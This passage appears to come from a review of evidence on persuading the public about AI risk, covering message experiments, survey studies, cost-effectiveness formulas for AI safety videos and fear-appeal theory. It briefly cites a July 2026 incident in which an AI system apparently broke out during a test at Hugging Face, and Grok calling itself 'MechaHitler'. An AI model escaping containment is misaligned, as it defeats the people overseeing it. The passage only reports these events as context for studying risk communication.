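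Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they left early because the talk did not convince them, the matched group's results overstate how persuasive it was. If all 40 had kept their first answer, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who analysed the results. Everyone answered the second survey the same evening, so the study did not measure what they believed a few weeks later.

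### Briefing packets, articles and short videos

Online studies largely avoid this kind of self-selection, because participants sign up for paid research rather than choosing to attend a talk about extinction. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited 900 Americans on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

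Hou and colleagues mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person changes what readers think about it. They randomly assigned most participants to read about language models or recommendation systems in one of two wordings. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think", for instance, while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The substance was otherwise the same. The wording made very little difference to what people thought about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing or AI's effect on society. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 measures.

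That result could also have meant that no short text can change anyone's views of AI. To rule this out, Hou and colleagues gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, the 97 people in the analysis had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

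Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses fit the data. Their Bayes factor of 37 for safety testing means that the answers are 37 times as probable if people's views changed as if they did not. The factor for AI's effect on society was about 147,000. The evidence was inconclusive for loss of control, the topic closest to extinction, and views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. So the articles made people think worse of AI without clearly persuading them that it might escape human control.

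Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers with their own earlier answers and not with the other groups, which makes the random assignment less useful. This matters most for safety testing. The questions about it were different after the reading, so a tougher second set could make it appear that readers had lost confidence in safety testing. The other four groups answered the same two sets, so a comparison with them would show how much of the change came from the questions. The result on AI's effect on society does not have this weakness, because there was only one question about it.

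After three alarming articles, participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. But participants who wanted to please them would probably also have agreed more strongly that humans might lose control, and the evidence for that increase was inconclusive. A more serious limit is that everyone in the analysis was paid $16.50 and had read the articles closely enough to answer at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. People who half-watch a video may react less. Hou and colleagues also did not question participants again later.

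*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) reports a German experiment on a related subject. The researchers randomly assigned 1,150 people to read a short mock newspaper article, either favourable or unfavourable, about robots that work beside people in factories. Which kind they read affected how they rated the robots' risks, benefits and overall value, and because assignment was random, the articles must have caused the difference. Nobody read a neutral article, so the researchers could not tell whether the favourable articles raised opinions or the unfavourable ones lowered them. The two kinds of article also made opposite factual claims, for example about whether robots make accidents more or less likely, so the effect is not purely one of framing.

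The earliest studies of extinction messages come from the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants more people to know about the risk. In December 2022 it ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants and a different news article or video. Before and after reading or watching, participants ranked events that might cause human extinction in the next century. The researchers counted participants as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up. The share who became more aware ranged from 26 to 64 percent across the surveys and averaged 40 percent. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had a somewhat larger effect than articles.

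In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven media items.

| Media item | More aware | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | – | About 4 points | 1.3 |
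| Fox News, video | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

The researchers noticed that people trusted Fox News less than most of the other outlets, and suggested that trusted sources persuade better. That is doubtful because one of the two Time articles raised the average estimate nearly three times as much as the other. An article's content may therefore matter more than its publisher. With 50 people per item, even the gap between 48 and 30 percent could be due to chance.

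The measure of awareness is also easy to satisfy. People asked to list possible causes of extinction just after watching a film about AI and extinction will tend to mention AI, whether or not they believe the film. Some of the 40 percent were therefore probably just remembering what they had watched a few minutes earlier. The rise in estimated probability is harder to explain as memory, but participants could still guess what the researchers hoped to find. Neither study had a group that watched something unrelated. The participants also came from Prolific, and one reader described its American members as unusually liberal and educated.

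Another problem is relying on people to report their own change of mind, as Noah Wilson did in a pilot study. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans, including 20 volunteers from his friends and family, one of four short texts about AI risk. They spent about three minutes on the material. Afterward, 79 percent said it had increased their concern, but Wilson had not measured their concern beforehand. Asking people how a text affected them encourages them to report an effect, and his friends and family had an added reason to give the answer he wanted.

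Wilson also reports a "medium" effect size (Cohen's *f* = 0.228) as proof that the texts had a moderate impact. Cohen's *f* measures how much the four groups differed from one another, and would be zero even if all four texts had doubled everybody's concern. Those differences were also small enough to be due to chance, so his figures do not establish how strongly any of the texts affected readers.

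### Whether the effects last

None of these researchers measured views again after the day of the study. The Existential Risk Observatory instead relied on earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. In a later comment on *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, its founder reported an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22 percent and estimated that the Observatory's media work had changed the minds of around 1.8 million people. The rate is close to half of the 40 percent in the first study, so the Observatory may well have assumed that half the effect persisted. The founder also said that the audience estimates, based mostly on newspaper circulation, might be too high.

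Following up with participants later is not especially difficult. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an experiment on correcting common misconceptions, repeated its questions after ten days and again after two months. Of the participants who had read a textbook passage, fewer than 1 percent had dropped out by the first follow-up and 8 percent by the second. A study of AI risk videos could use the same schedule.

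Two older films give some idea of what it might find. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack, on a single evening in November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with an effect on public opinion, but the evidence for that is weaker than the film's reputation suggests. *Before and After The Day After* (1986), by William Adams and colleagues, reports polls of Americans taken just before and just after the broadcast, which found little change in their political views. Many viewers were already afraid of nuclear war, so the film may have had few people left to convince. A poll taken straight afterwards would also miss any slower effect, such as one from weeks of discussion.

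The film may have had more effect on Ronald Reagan, who watched it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles, but he had many other reasons for doing so, and nobody can say how much the film contributed.

Researchers have better evidence about *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary on climate change. Jessica Nolan (2010) found that people who had watched it knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their emissions. A month later, they had not reliably acted on that willingness.

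In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), Grant Jacobsen tested whether *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments that fund emissions cuts elsewhere. He compared sales in places near cinemas that showed the film with sales in places farther away. In the two months after the release, sales within ten miles of those cinemas rose by 50 percent relative to the rest. The two sets of places had similar buying patterns at other times, so the film probably caused the rise. Because he used sales instead of survey answers, buyers could not have been trying to please a researcher. But Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought an offset because of the film bought another one a year later.

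Viewers of *An Inconvenient Truth* could act on the problem by buying something, an option most AI risk videos don't offer. If even this film led mostly to one-off purchases, a video with no obvious next step is unlikely to change behaviour for long without further prompting. This is only an analogy, since people may not respond to AI as they do to climate change.

### The viewer-minute formula

People who fund and make AI risk videos need to choose between projects without this kind of evidence. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a measure that they could calculate from figures that already existed. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds such videos. For any channel, they multiply six numbers:

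> quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × quality of audience × fidelity of message × alignment of message

They then divide the result by the cost of the videos, including the value of the makers' unpaid time. Suppose a 12-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, for a total of 400,000 minutes. If the three quality scores are 4, 0.5 and 1, the total doubles to 800,000, and a video that cost $4,000 would get 200 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good AI risk channels get between 150 and 300. For comparison, they calculate that paying people the average world income to watch would buy ten unadjusted minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about eight.

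The first three numbers are measurements or estimates, but the three quality scores are mostly judgement:

- Quality of audience is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world. It rises if viewers have more influence or money, or are at a turning point in their careers, and Abramovitch suggests that it could reach a billion for an audience made up of the US president alone.
- Fidelity of message is how much a minute of the video is worth, in importance and clarity, compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video. If it takes two minutes to do as much good as one minute of Miles, the score is 0.5.
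- Alignment of message is how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite.

Abramovitch watched many of the videos and set the scores himself after discussions with Chen. He gave Miles's audience a 12 and Rational Animations' audience a 4, largely because of his informal poll of about 50 people, nearly all of whom he had met at a San Francisco workspace or a weekly social event. He acknowledges that this favours people already close to AI safety. Anyone can enter different scores in his public spreadsheet, and someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense could reasonably enter −1 for alignment, which would make the most successful channels come out as the most harmful.

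Several creators objected that even the measured inputs were wrong. Miles wrote that Abramovitch had overestimated his funding by a factor of about three and left out his videos on another channel, Computerphile, which account for most of the time people spend watching him. He calculated that his cost-effectiveness was 12 to 15 times as high as Abramovitch's figure. Part of the gap comes from counting unpaid work as a cost. Michaël Trazzi, who makes TikTok clips and longer videos about AI safety, said that Abramovitch had underestimated the viewing time of his clips by a factor of ten. With Trazzi's own data on costs and minutes, his score rose from 18 to 389. Errors of this size can reorder the whole ranking even without any disagreement about quality.

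Michael Dickens, another reader, suspects that the hundredth minute somebody watches matters far less than the first, and that the formula, which counts both equally, therefore overrates long videos. When he ranked the same channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, ahead of AI in Context with 36 and Rational Animations with 5. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a one-minute video. Drew Spartz of Species gave that reply some support, writing that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for one of a long video. Advertisers have a strong interest in knowing which formats influence people, though selling a product is easier than persuading someone to change career.

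The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys provide a little direct evidence on the effect of length. Longer articles tended to raise awareness in more people, but the relationship was weak for videos, and the researchers said they would need more data. Nobody appears to have tested the same video at several lengths, the obvious way to settle the disagreement.

The total minutes watched can also include the same person many times. Trazzi believes that people who like AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels, and says he watched several videos about *AI 2027* himself. The formula counts each viewing separately, although the fifth video about one scenario probably teaches a viewer much less than the first. Another reader pointed out that an estimate for the whole genre should include channels that failed, since funders pay for those too.

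The most basic objection is that the formula measures watching instead of its effects. Lucia, a reader, wanted Abramovitch and Chen to also trace how viewing changes knowledge, then behaviour, and finally lowers risk. Another commenter compared viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents. Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, noted that YouTube offers no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds, and suggested putting questions inside the videos. At his own workshops on AI, the share of people who thought AI would be as important as the evolution of humans rose from about 10 percent at the start to about 40 percent at the end. His method would produce far more data than a view counter, but these are again same-day answers without a comparison group.

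The formula also leaves out accuracy. Fidelity measures how well a message gets through, and alignment measures whether the funder likes it, so a false but vivid video could score highly on both. A commenter on *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* complained that the channel's first video gives the impression that most AI experts accept the core of *AI 2027*. The commenter cited a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. Experts may have changed their minds since then, but even if the complaint is right, the formula would not lower the video's score.

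Despite these weaknesses, people have begun to use such figures to promote new projects. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* invites applications for a paid three-month programme for 20 creators, and opens with an estimate that each dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes. Mox is the San Francisco workspace where Abramovitch found many of the people he polled.

### Counting actions instead

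A few days after the original post, Trazzi (2025) proposed an alternative in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*. It keeps the three quality scores but replaces minutes with the number of views multiplied by the share that lead to a successful action. His main example is a May 2025 video by a small channel called Siliconversations, which showed viewers how to email their political representatives about AI in 17 seconds with a tool from ControlAI. At least 2,000 emails followed from no more than 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5 percent.

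The film that Rational Animations made with ControlAI got about 1.4 million views but led to many fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to at both organisations. At the rate of the smaller Siliconversations video, it would have produced 35,000. Trazzi thinks the Siliconversations video prompted so many because its maker devoted all of it to sending emails, instead of discussing AI risk in general and leaving a link in the comments. If he is right, how a video presents the viewer's role greatly affects what the viewer does next, even when the audience is small.

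Other explanations are possible. People who click on a video about a 17-second trick may already be willing to try it, and subscribers to a small channel may be more loyal than strangers who come across a popular film. One person can also write to several representatives, so 2,000 emails may have come from far fewer than 2,000 people. Still, an email is better evidence than minutes of viewing or a raised estimate on a survey, because it is something a viewer did.

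A ranking by emails would be biased towards whatever viewers can do immediately. Trazzi recognises this, and adds that some videos may be the first step in a career change that takes years. A count of clicks in the first week would have missed the people who came to work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Trazzi would compare short clips with other short clips and podcasts with podcasts, because clips and podcasts serve different stages of the same process.

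### AI in Context's costs and audience

AI in Context, run by 80,000 Hours, has published the most detailed figures of any AI risk channel. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), Chana Messinger, who runs the organisation's video programme, explains what it spent and what it got in return. Her team had expected the first video, about *AI 2027*, to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The second video was about an episode in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

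| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |

Dividing the first video's $160,000 by its 1.4 million hours gives about $0.11 per hour watched. The same calculation for the second gives about $0.42, slightly more than the $0.39 that Messinger reports. The cost depends on how one values staff time. Abramovitch and Chen had used a total of $126,000 for the first video, which gives $0.09 an hour. In their unit, $0.11 an hour is about 525 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality.

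An hour of video may be worth much less to 80,000 Hours than an hour spent reading its website, where visitors have usually come looking for career advice. Video viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and probably pay less attention, but most of them would never have found the organisation otherwise. Messinger gives a range of reasonable estimates for the value of a video hour, from 1/3 to 1/300 of a reading hour. At 1/3, three hours of video equal one hour of reading, so the video equivalent of a reading hour costs about $0.33. At 1/300 it costs about $33, which she still considers low compared with many other programmes that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile.

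Because the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom, the value of the videos is almost entirely uncertain. The number of views and the production budget are known quite precisely, but the answer depends far more on the guess about what an hour of viewing achieves. The team also can't expect every video to do as well as the first. After the first release, Messinger predicted a drop for the next video, which got less than a third as many views.

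Other signs that people liked the videos do not show whether watching changed what they believed or did, either. About 4 percent of views of the first video led to a like, and 97 percent of those who rated it liked it. Some commenters called it speculative or alarmist, and others praised the acting, lighting and research. Hank Green told his followers to watch the second video twice so that YouTube would recommend it more widely. Messinger saw no clear increase in views afterwards, though many new subscribers said they had come because of Green.

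Messinger writes that her team lacks good data on who is watching and on whether the videos change anyone's behaviour. The team wants viewers to act on what they learn, but was not sure what to ask of them. A commenter on her post, from an organisation that evaluates animal charities, asked what the videos were meant to achieve and said that animal campaigners have the same trouble showing that documentaries work. Messinger agreed that this was the biggest open question for her team, and hoped to have a clearer answer within a quarter or two. 80,000 Hours does not appear to have published one since.

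Some of the missing data should be fairly easy to collect. Trazzi suggested that 80,000 Hours check whether visits to its website and those of the other organisations linked under the video rose after the first million views. 80,000 Hours could also invite a random half of a group of volunteers to watch one of the videos, then ask all the volunteers a month later what they believe about AI and what they have done about it.

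## Extinction or everyday harms: which message moves people

The main claim of an *extinction message* is that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. An *everyday-harm message* is about something people already meet or can easily picture, such as lost jobs or danger to children. Studies of a single talk or film cannot show which works better, because the audience hears only one. Researchers who compared the two found that everyday-harm messages make people more willing to act than extinction messages do. There is much less evidence that this willingness would lead to rules to prevent a catastrophe.

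### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues, who advise campaigners to begin with everyday harms, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages were similar in length, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

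Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times on average. A message scores above zero if people choose it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and below zero if the reverse is true. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate everything as important.

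Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also scored well, and all three did so about equally. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, followed by inequality and mental health, with existential risk last. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues write that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

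The test measures how willing people say they are to act on one message compared with another. It does not measure belief or interest. A person could be convinced that AI might end humanity and still doubt that a petition would help. The Species video that became popular after its title mentioned murder suggests that alarming claims can attract viewers, whether or not those viewers then act.

A MaxDiff ranking also cannot show whether any of the messages work, because it would still rank them if all 18 made people keener to act, or if none did. Forced choices can also turn small differences into a clear order. When Clearer Thinking had people rate 16 worries about AI instead, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control stood out, and nearly all the rest got similar ratings.

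Averages may hide a minority whom extinction moves strongly. An extinction message that turned one listener in fifty into an activist and had no effect on the rest would do badly in this test, but it might still build a bigger movement than a jobs message that most people mildly prefer. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend concentrating on two politically active groups from an earlier five-country survey, rather than on the average citizen.

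Even the success of the jobs theme is hard to interpret, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was up to them. That may be changing. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79 percent of Americans worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of entire industries.

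### Differences other than the theme

Messages of equal length can differ in how believable they are, how soon the harm would come, and whether anyone could prevent it. A respondent who picks a message about jobs over one about extinction may find the jobs message more relevant to her life or think it more likely to be true.

With only three messages per theme, a single message can also change a theme's result. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did so badly that without it the theme's average would have risen to about zero. A better-written extinction message might likewise have raised its theme's average, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the persuasive tactic.

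The inequality message may have done poorly in the MaxDiff test because of its wording. In a poll of American voters reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, statements that AI works against ordinary workers and for a rich elite won more net agreement than any others. The two results can also both be right, because agreeing with a statement is different from being ready to act on it. *UK Compass*, a British report on voters and AI, found that the strongest policy messages named who was responsible, what was at stake and what should be done. A message on any theme can include or omit these features, which correspond to parts of the frame.

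The MaxDiff format probably puts extinction at a disadvantage, because each message is only one or two sentences long and extinction takes more explaining than unemployment. In Wilson's pilot, 52 percent of those who read a three-minute article on superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These self-reports suggest that a longer text about extinction might do better, but they cannot show that it would outperform an equally long one about jobs.

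Trippenbach and colleagues also had a stake in the result. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which says it uses media to "create urgency" and encourage action on AI risks. Before the message test, Seismic had presented its five-country survey, *On the Razor's Edge*, as evidence that the public was ready to mobilise around families, jobs and mental health. The researchers then chose the themes and controlled the wording. A poor score for extinction supported the strategy they were recommending, though they had no reason to want people to dismiss the risk. The test would have been fairer if ControlAI had written the extinction messages. The forum post *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes a neutral body to do such testing, modelled on the British organisation Climate Outreach.

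### A British trial

A larger study using a different method found a similar result about extinction. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, ran a randomised experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by the organisation's founder, reports the results as an index of willingness to act, on which environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

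These scores are not percentages, so a score of 14 does not mean 14 percent of people would act on extinction. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is stronger evidence than a stated intention. But the founder gives that figure for all participants combined, so we can't tell from it which topic produced the most signatures.

The trial partly addresses the complaint that MaxDiff gives extinction too little space, because participants spent time reading about each harm before the researchers measured their willingness to act. It also casts doubt on the idea that jobs are always the best topic, since environmental harm, which was not one of the American themes, did much better. In an online experiment, Brodeur likewise found that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation.

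Social Change Lab wanted to help campaigners too, and in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promises evidence that AI safety advocates can use immediately. The lab has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, among others, so the environmental result would be more convincing if an unconnected team reproduced it. However, the lab registered its plan in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. It also acknowledges in the proposal that messages that work in an experiment may fail in a real campaign.

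### Searches after AI-related suicides

Trippenbach and colleagues support their message test with worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, after news of the deaths of a Belgian man, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, respectively. Searches for "AI regulation" rose during the third peak. The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect on searches for "AI extinction".

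The sequence fits their argument, but only the last of the three suicide stories, Raine's, came with a clear rise in searches about regulation. If such stories reliably made people want rules, the first two should have too. Raine's case may have received more coverage, or people may have reacted to several deaths together. Other AI news, such as the late August 2025 headlines about the industry's new super PACs, could also have contributed.

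Search data does not show which of these explanations is correct. A parent who wants stricter rules, a student writing an essay and a lobbyist who opposes regulation all look the same in the figures. Google Trends shows relative interest rather than the number of searches, so a phrase can appear to attract almost no interest when compared with a far more popular one. People who are afraid of AI may also search for "will AI kill us" or the name of a film instead of "AI extinction".

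Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to coverage of Raine's death. If they are right, news about an everyday harm can lead people to look up a catastrophic one. That would support their strategy, but the search data cannot show that the same people looked up both.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

*Crowding out* is the claim that worry about one danger reduces worry about another. Critics of extinction warnings often say that these warnings reduce worry about the harms AI causes today. *Big bang, low bar* reports that *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

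In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this between February and June 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in content more than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

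In both experiments that used a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. Ratings of present harms also rose in six of the seven estimates, so worry about catastrophe does not seem to have replaced worry about present harms.

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
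|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The figures in brackets are P values, corrected for the large number of tests. A result is usually treated as more than chance if its P value is below 0.05, and only one of the seven results meets that threshold. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 narrowly misses it and is the best evidence of crowding out. Study 3 measured the same thing with a larger sample and found a small rise. Its uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as the one in Study 2 unlikely among those participants. However, half the people in Study 2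 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI and that extinction stories use it up. The article's title is slightly stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi summarise as no consistent evidence of distraction. A blogger goes further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, writing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically distract from present ones.

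Participants rated existential harms as much less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. This is strange, because human extinction would almost by definition have more impact than biased software. Some people may have pictured something milder than extinction, or used the scale to express how seriously they took each harm, so the ratings are a rough guide to what people believe.

Ratings also don't capture competition for limited attention. A participant can give both kinds of harm a 10, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords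 said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. To test whether extinction warnings have this effect, researchers would have to compare news coverage, hearings and grants before and after a major warning.

Campaigners on present harms and on extinction can also work together. PauseAI organised its London march in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a group focused on AI's existing harms, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the two groups were there in equal numbers. The march is therefore a poor measure of how many people will march over extinction alone, although the founder used it as one.

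### From everyday harms to rules on catastrophic risk

Even if everyday harms move more people, they might not do more to prevent a catastrophe. For pressure over jobs or children to produce the broad rules that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, four things would have to be true:

1. People who say they would act have to do so, and continue until politicians notice.
2. Politicians have to respond with general duties, such as safety tests and audits, rather than a narrow fix.
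3. Those duties have to apply to the systems that could cause a catastrophe, including ones that companies use only internally.
4. Enough supporters have to keep up the pressure after they win on the issue that first moved them.

The campaigns against data centres are good evidence for the first condition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against them, and that local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But these campaigners mostly care about water, electricity bills and noise. When they win, a building is delayed or goes somewhere else, and AI companies do not have to change how they test their systems.

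The second condition held for Britain's Online Safety Act, for example. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually became one political agenda. They call this comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction, and warn that the industry could dismiss a campaign about everyday harms as a moral panic.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why the third condition matters. It happened during a test, so a law that only required tests before public release would not have prevented it. Preventing it would have taken rules about how companies contain their systems during tests, and parents worried about chatbots have little reason to ask for such rules. The founder calls the overlap between everyday and catastrophic safeguards the least proven part of the argument.

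Jobs scored about four times as high as extinction in the British trial (58 against 14). A generous assumption is that a jobs campaign would therefore move four times as many people. It would then do more against catastrophic risk than an extinction campaign only if each person it moved added more than a quarter as much pressure for the relevant rules as a person moved by the extinction message. That seems achievable for a campaign that demands independent safety tests, but much harder for one that asks only for retraining.

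### Messages since the July break-in

All these experiments took place before July 2026, when it was easier to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. No randomised comparison of extinction and everyday-harm messages appears to have been published since. The best newer evidence comes from focus groups run by the research company Engagious and described in its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious held one round in late July and another in mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

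The Engagious scripts began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered future catastrophes and ended with proposed rules. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

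Engagious made other changes between the rounds besides adding the break-in. The second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made listeners less suspicious, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious's summary gives no scores or group sizes. The result is still plausible, because a real event gives people something to picture, which Trippenbach and colleagues thought extinction messages lacked. An explainer could use the break-in to connect a familiar worry about careless companies with a less familiar one about losing control of AI.

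Engagious also found that participants in the first round supported its proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The rules included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for crises. This is encouraging for the everyday-harm strategy, since people apparently don't have to expect extinction to back safeguards against it. But participants were responding to a list Engagious had prepared, and might not have called for those rules on their own.

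Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that rules would bind the United States but not China, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the specific measures too, though some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them competently.

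## Fear, hope and the sense that something can be done

The liberals in the focus groups who doubted that companies would obey new rules lacked *efficacy*, the belief that a proposed response would work and that one can help bring it about. Research on other dangers suggests that frightening messages are more persuasive when they also give people this belief. A video about a virus can do this more easily than one about superintelligence, because viewers can wash their hands or get vaccinated but can do very little about AI by themselves.

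### How fear might lead to action

A *fear appeal* is a message that describes a danger in order to get people to follow its advice. The standard account of how fear appeals work is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people make up to two judgements:

1. They judge the threat, by considering how bad the harm would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (their susceptibility). Anyone who finds the threat trivial or remote loses interest here.
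2. Those who do feel threatened become afraid and judge the response. They consider whether the recommended action would prevent the harm (*response efficacy*) and whether they could carry it out (*self-efficacy*).

People who feel threatened act to reduce the danger if they believe they can do something useful about it. If they don't, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying that the danger is real or dismissing the message as manipulation.

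Suppose an AI video has spent ten minutes on the July break-in at Hugging Face and on what more capable systems might do. It could end like this:

> The next AI agents will be more capable than today's, and if we lose control of them, everyone you know could die. The companies won't stop, governments can't keep up, and nobody knows how to make these systems safe.

Another version could keep the first sentence and replace the second.

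> The next AI agents will be more capable than these, and if we lose control of them, everyone you know could die. Governments can require outside inspections before companies train anything stronger. In Britain, a bereaved father's campaign helped bring about a broad law on online safety. The link below drafts an email to your representative, and sending it takes a minute.

Both endings describe the same severe threat and include the viewer in it. The model predicts that after the first, many frightened viewers will try to forget the video or dismiss it as nonsense. The second offers some evidence that political pressure works and an easy way to apply it, so more frightened viewers should send the email. Neither ending should have much effect on viewers who found the previous ten minutes unconvincing, because they never reach the second judgement.

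The British example is the weakest part of the second ending. It shows that campaigns can produce laws, but a thoughtful viewer may notice that it gives no reason to think a law could control a superintelligence.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

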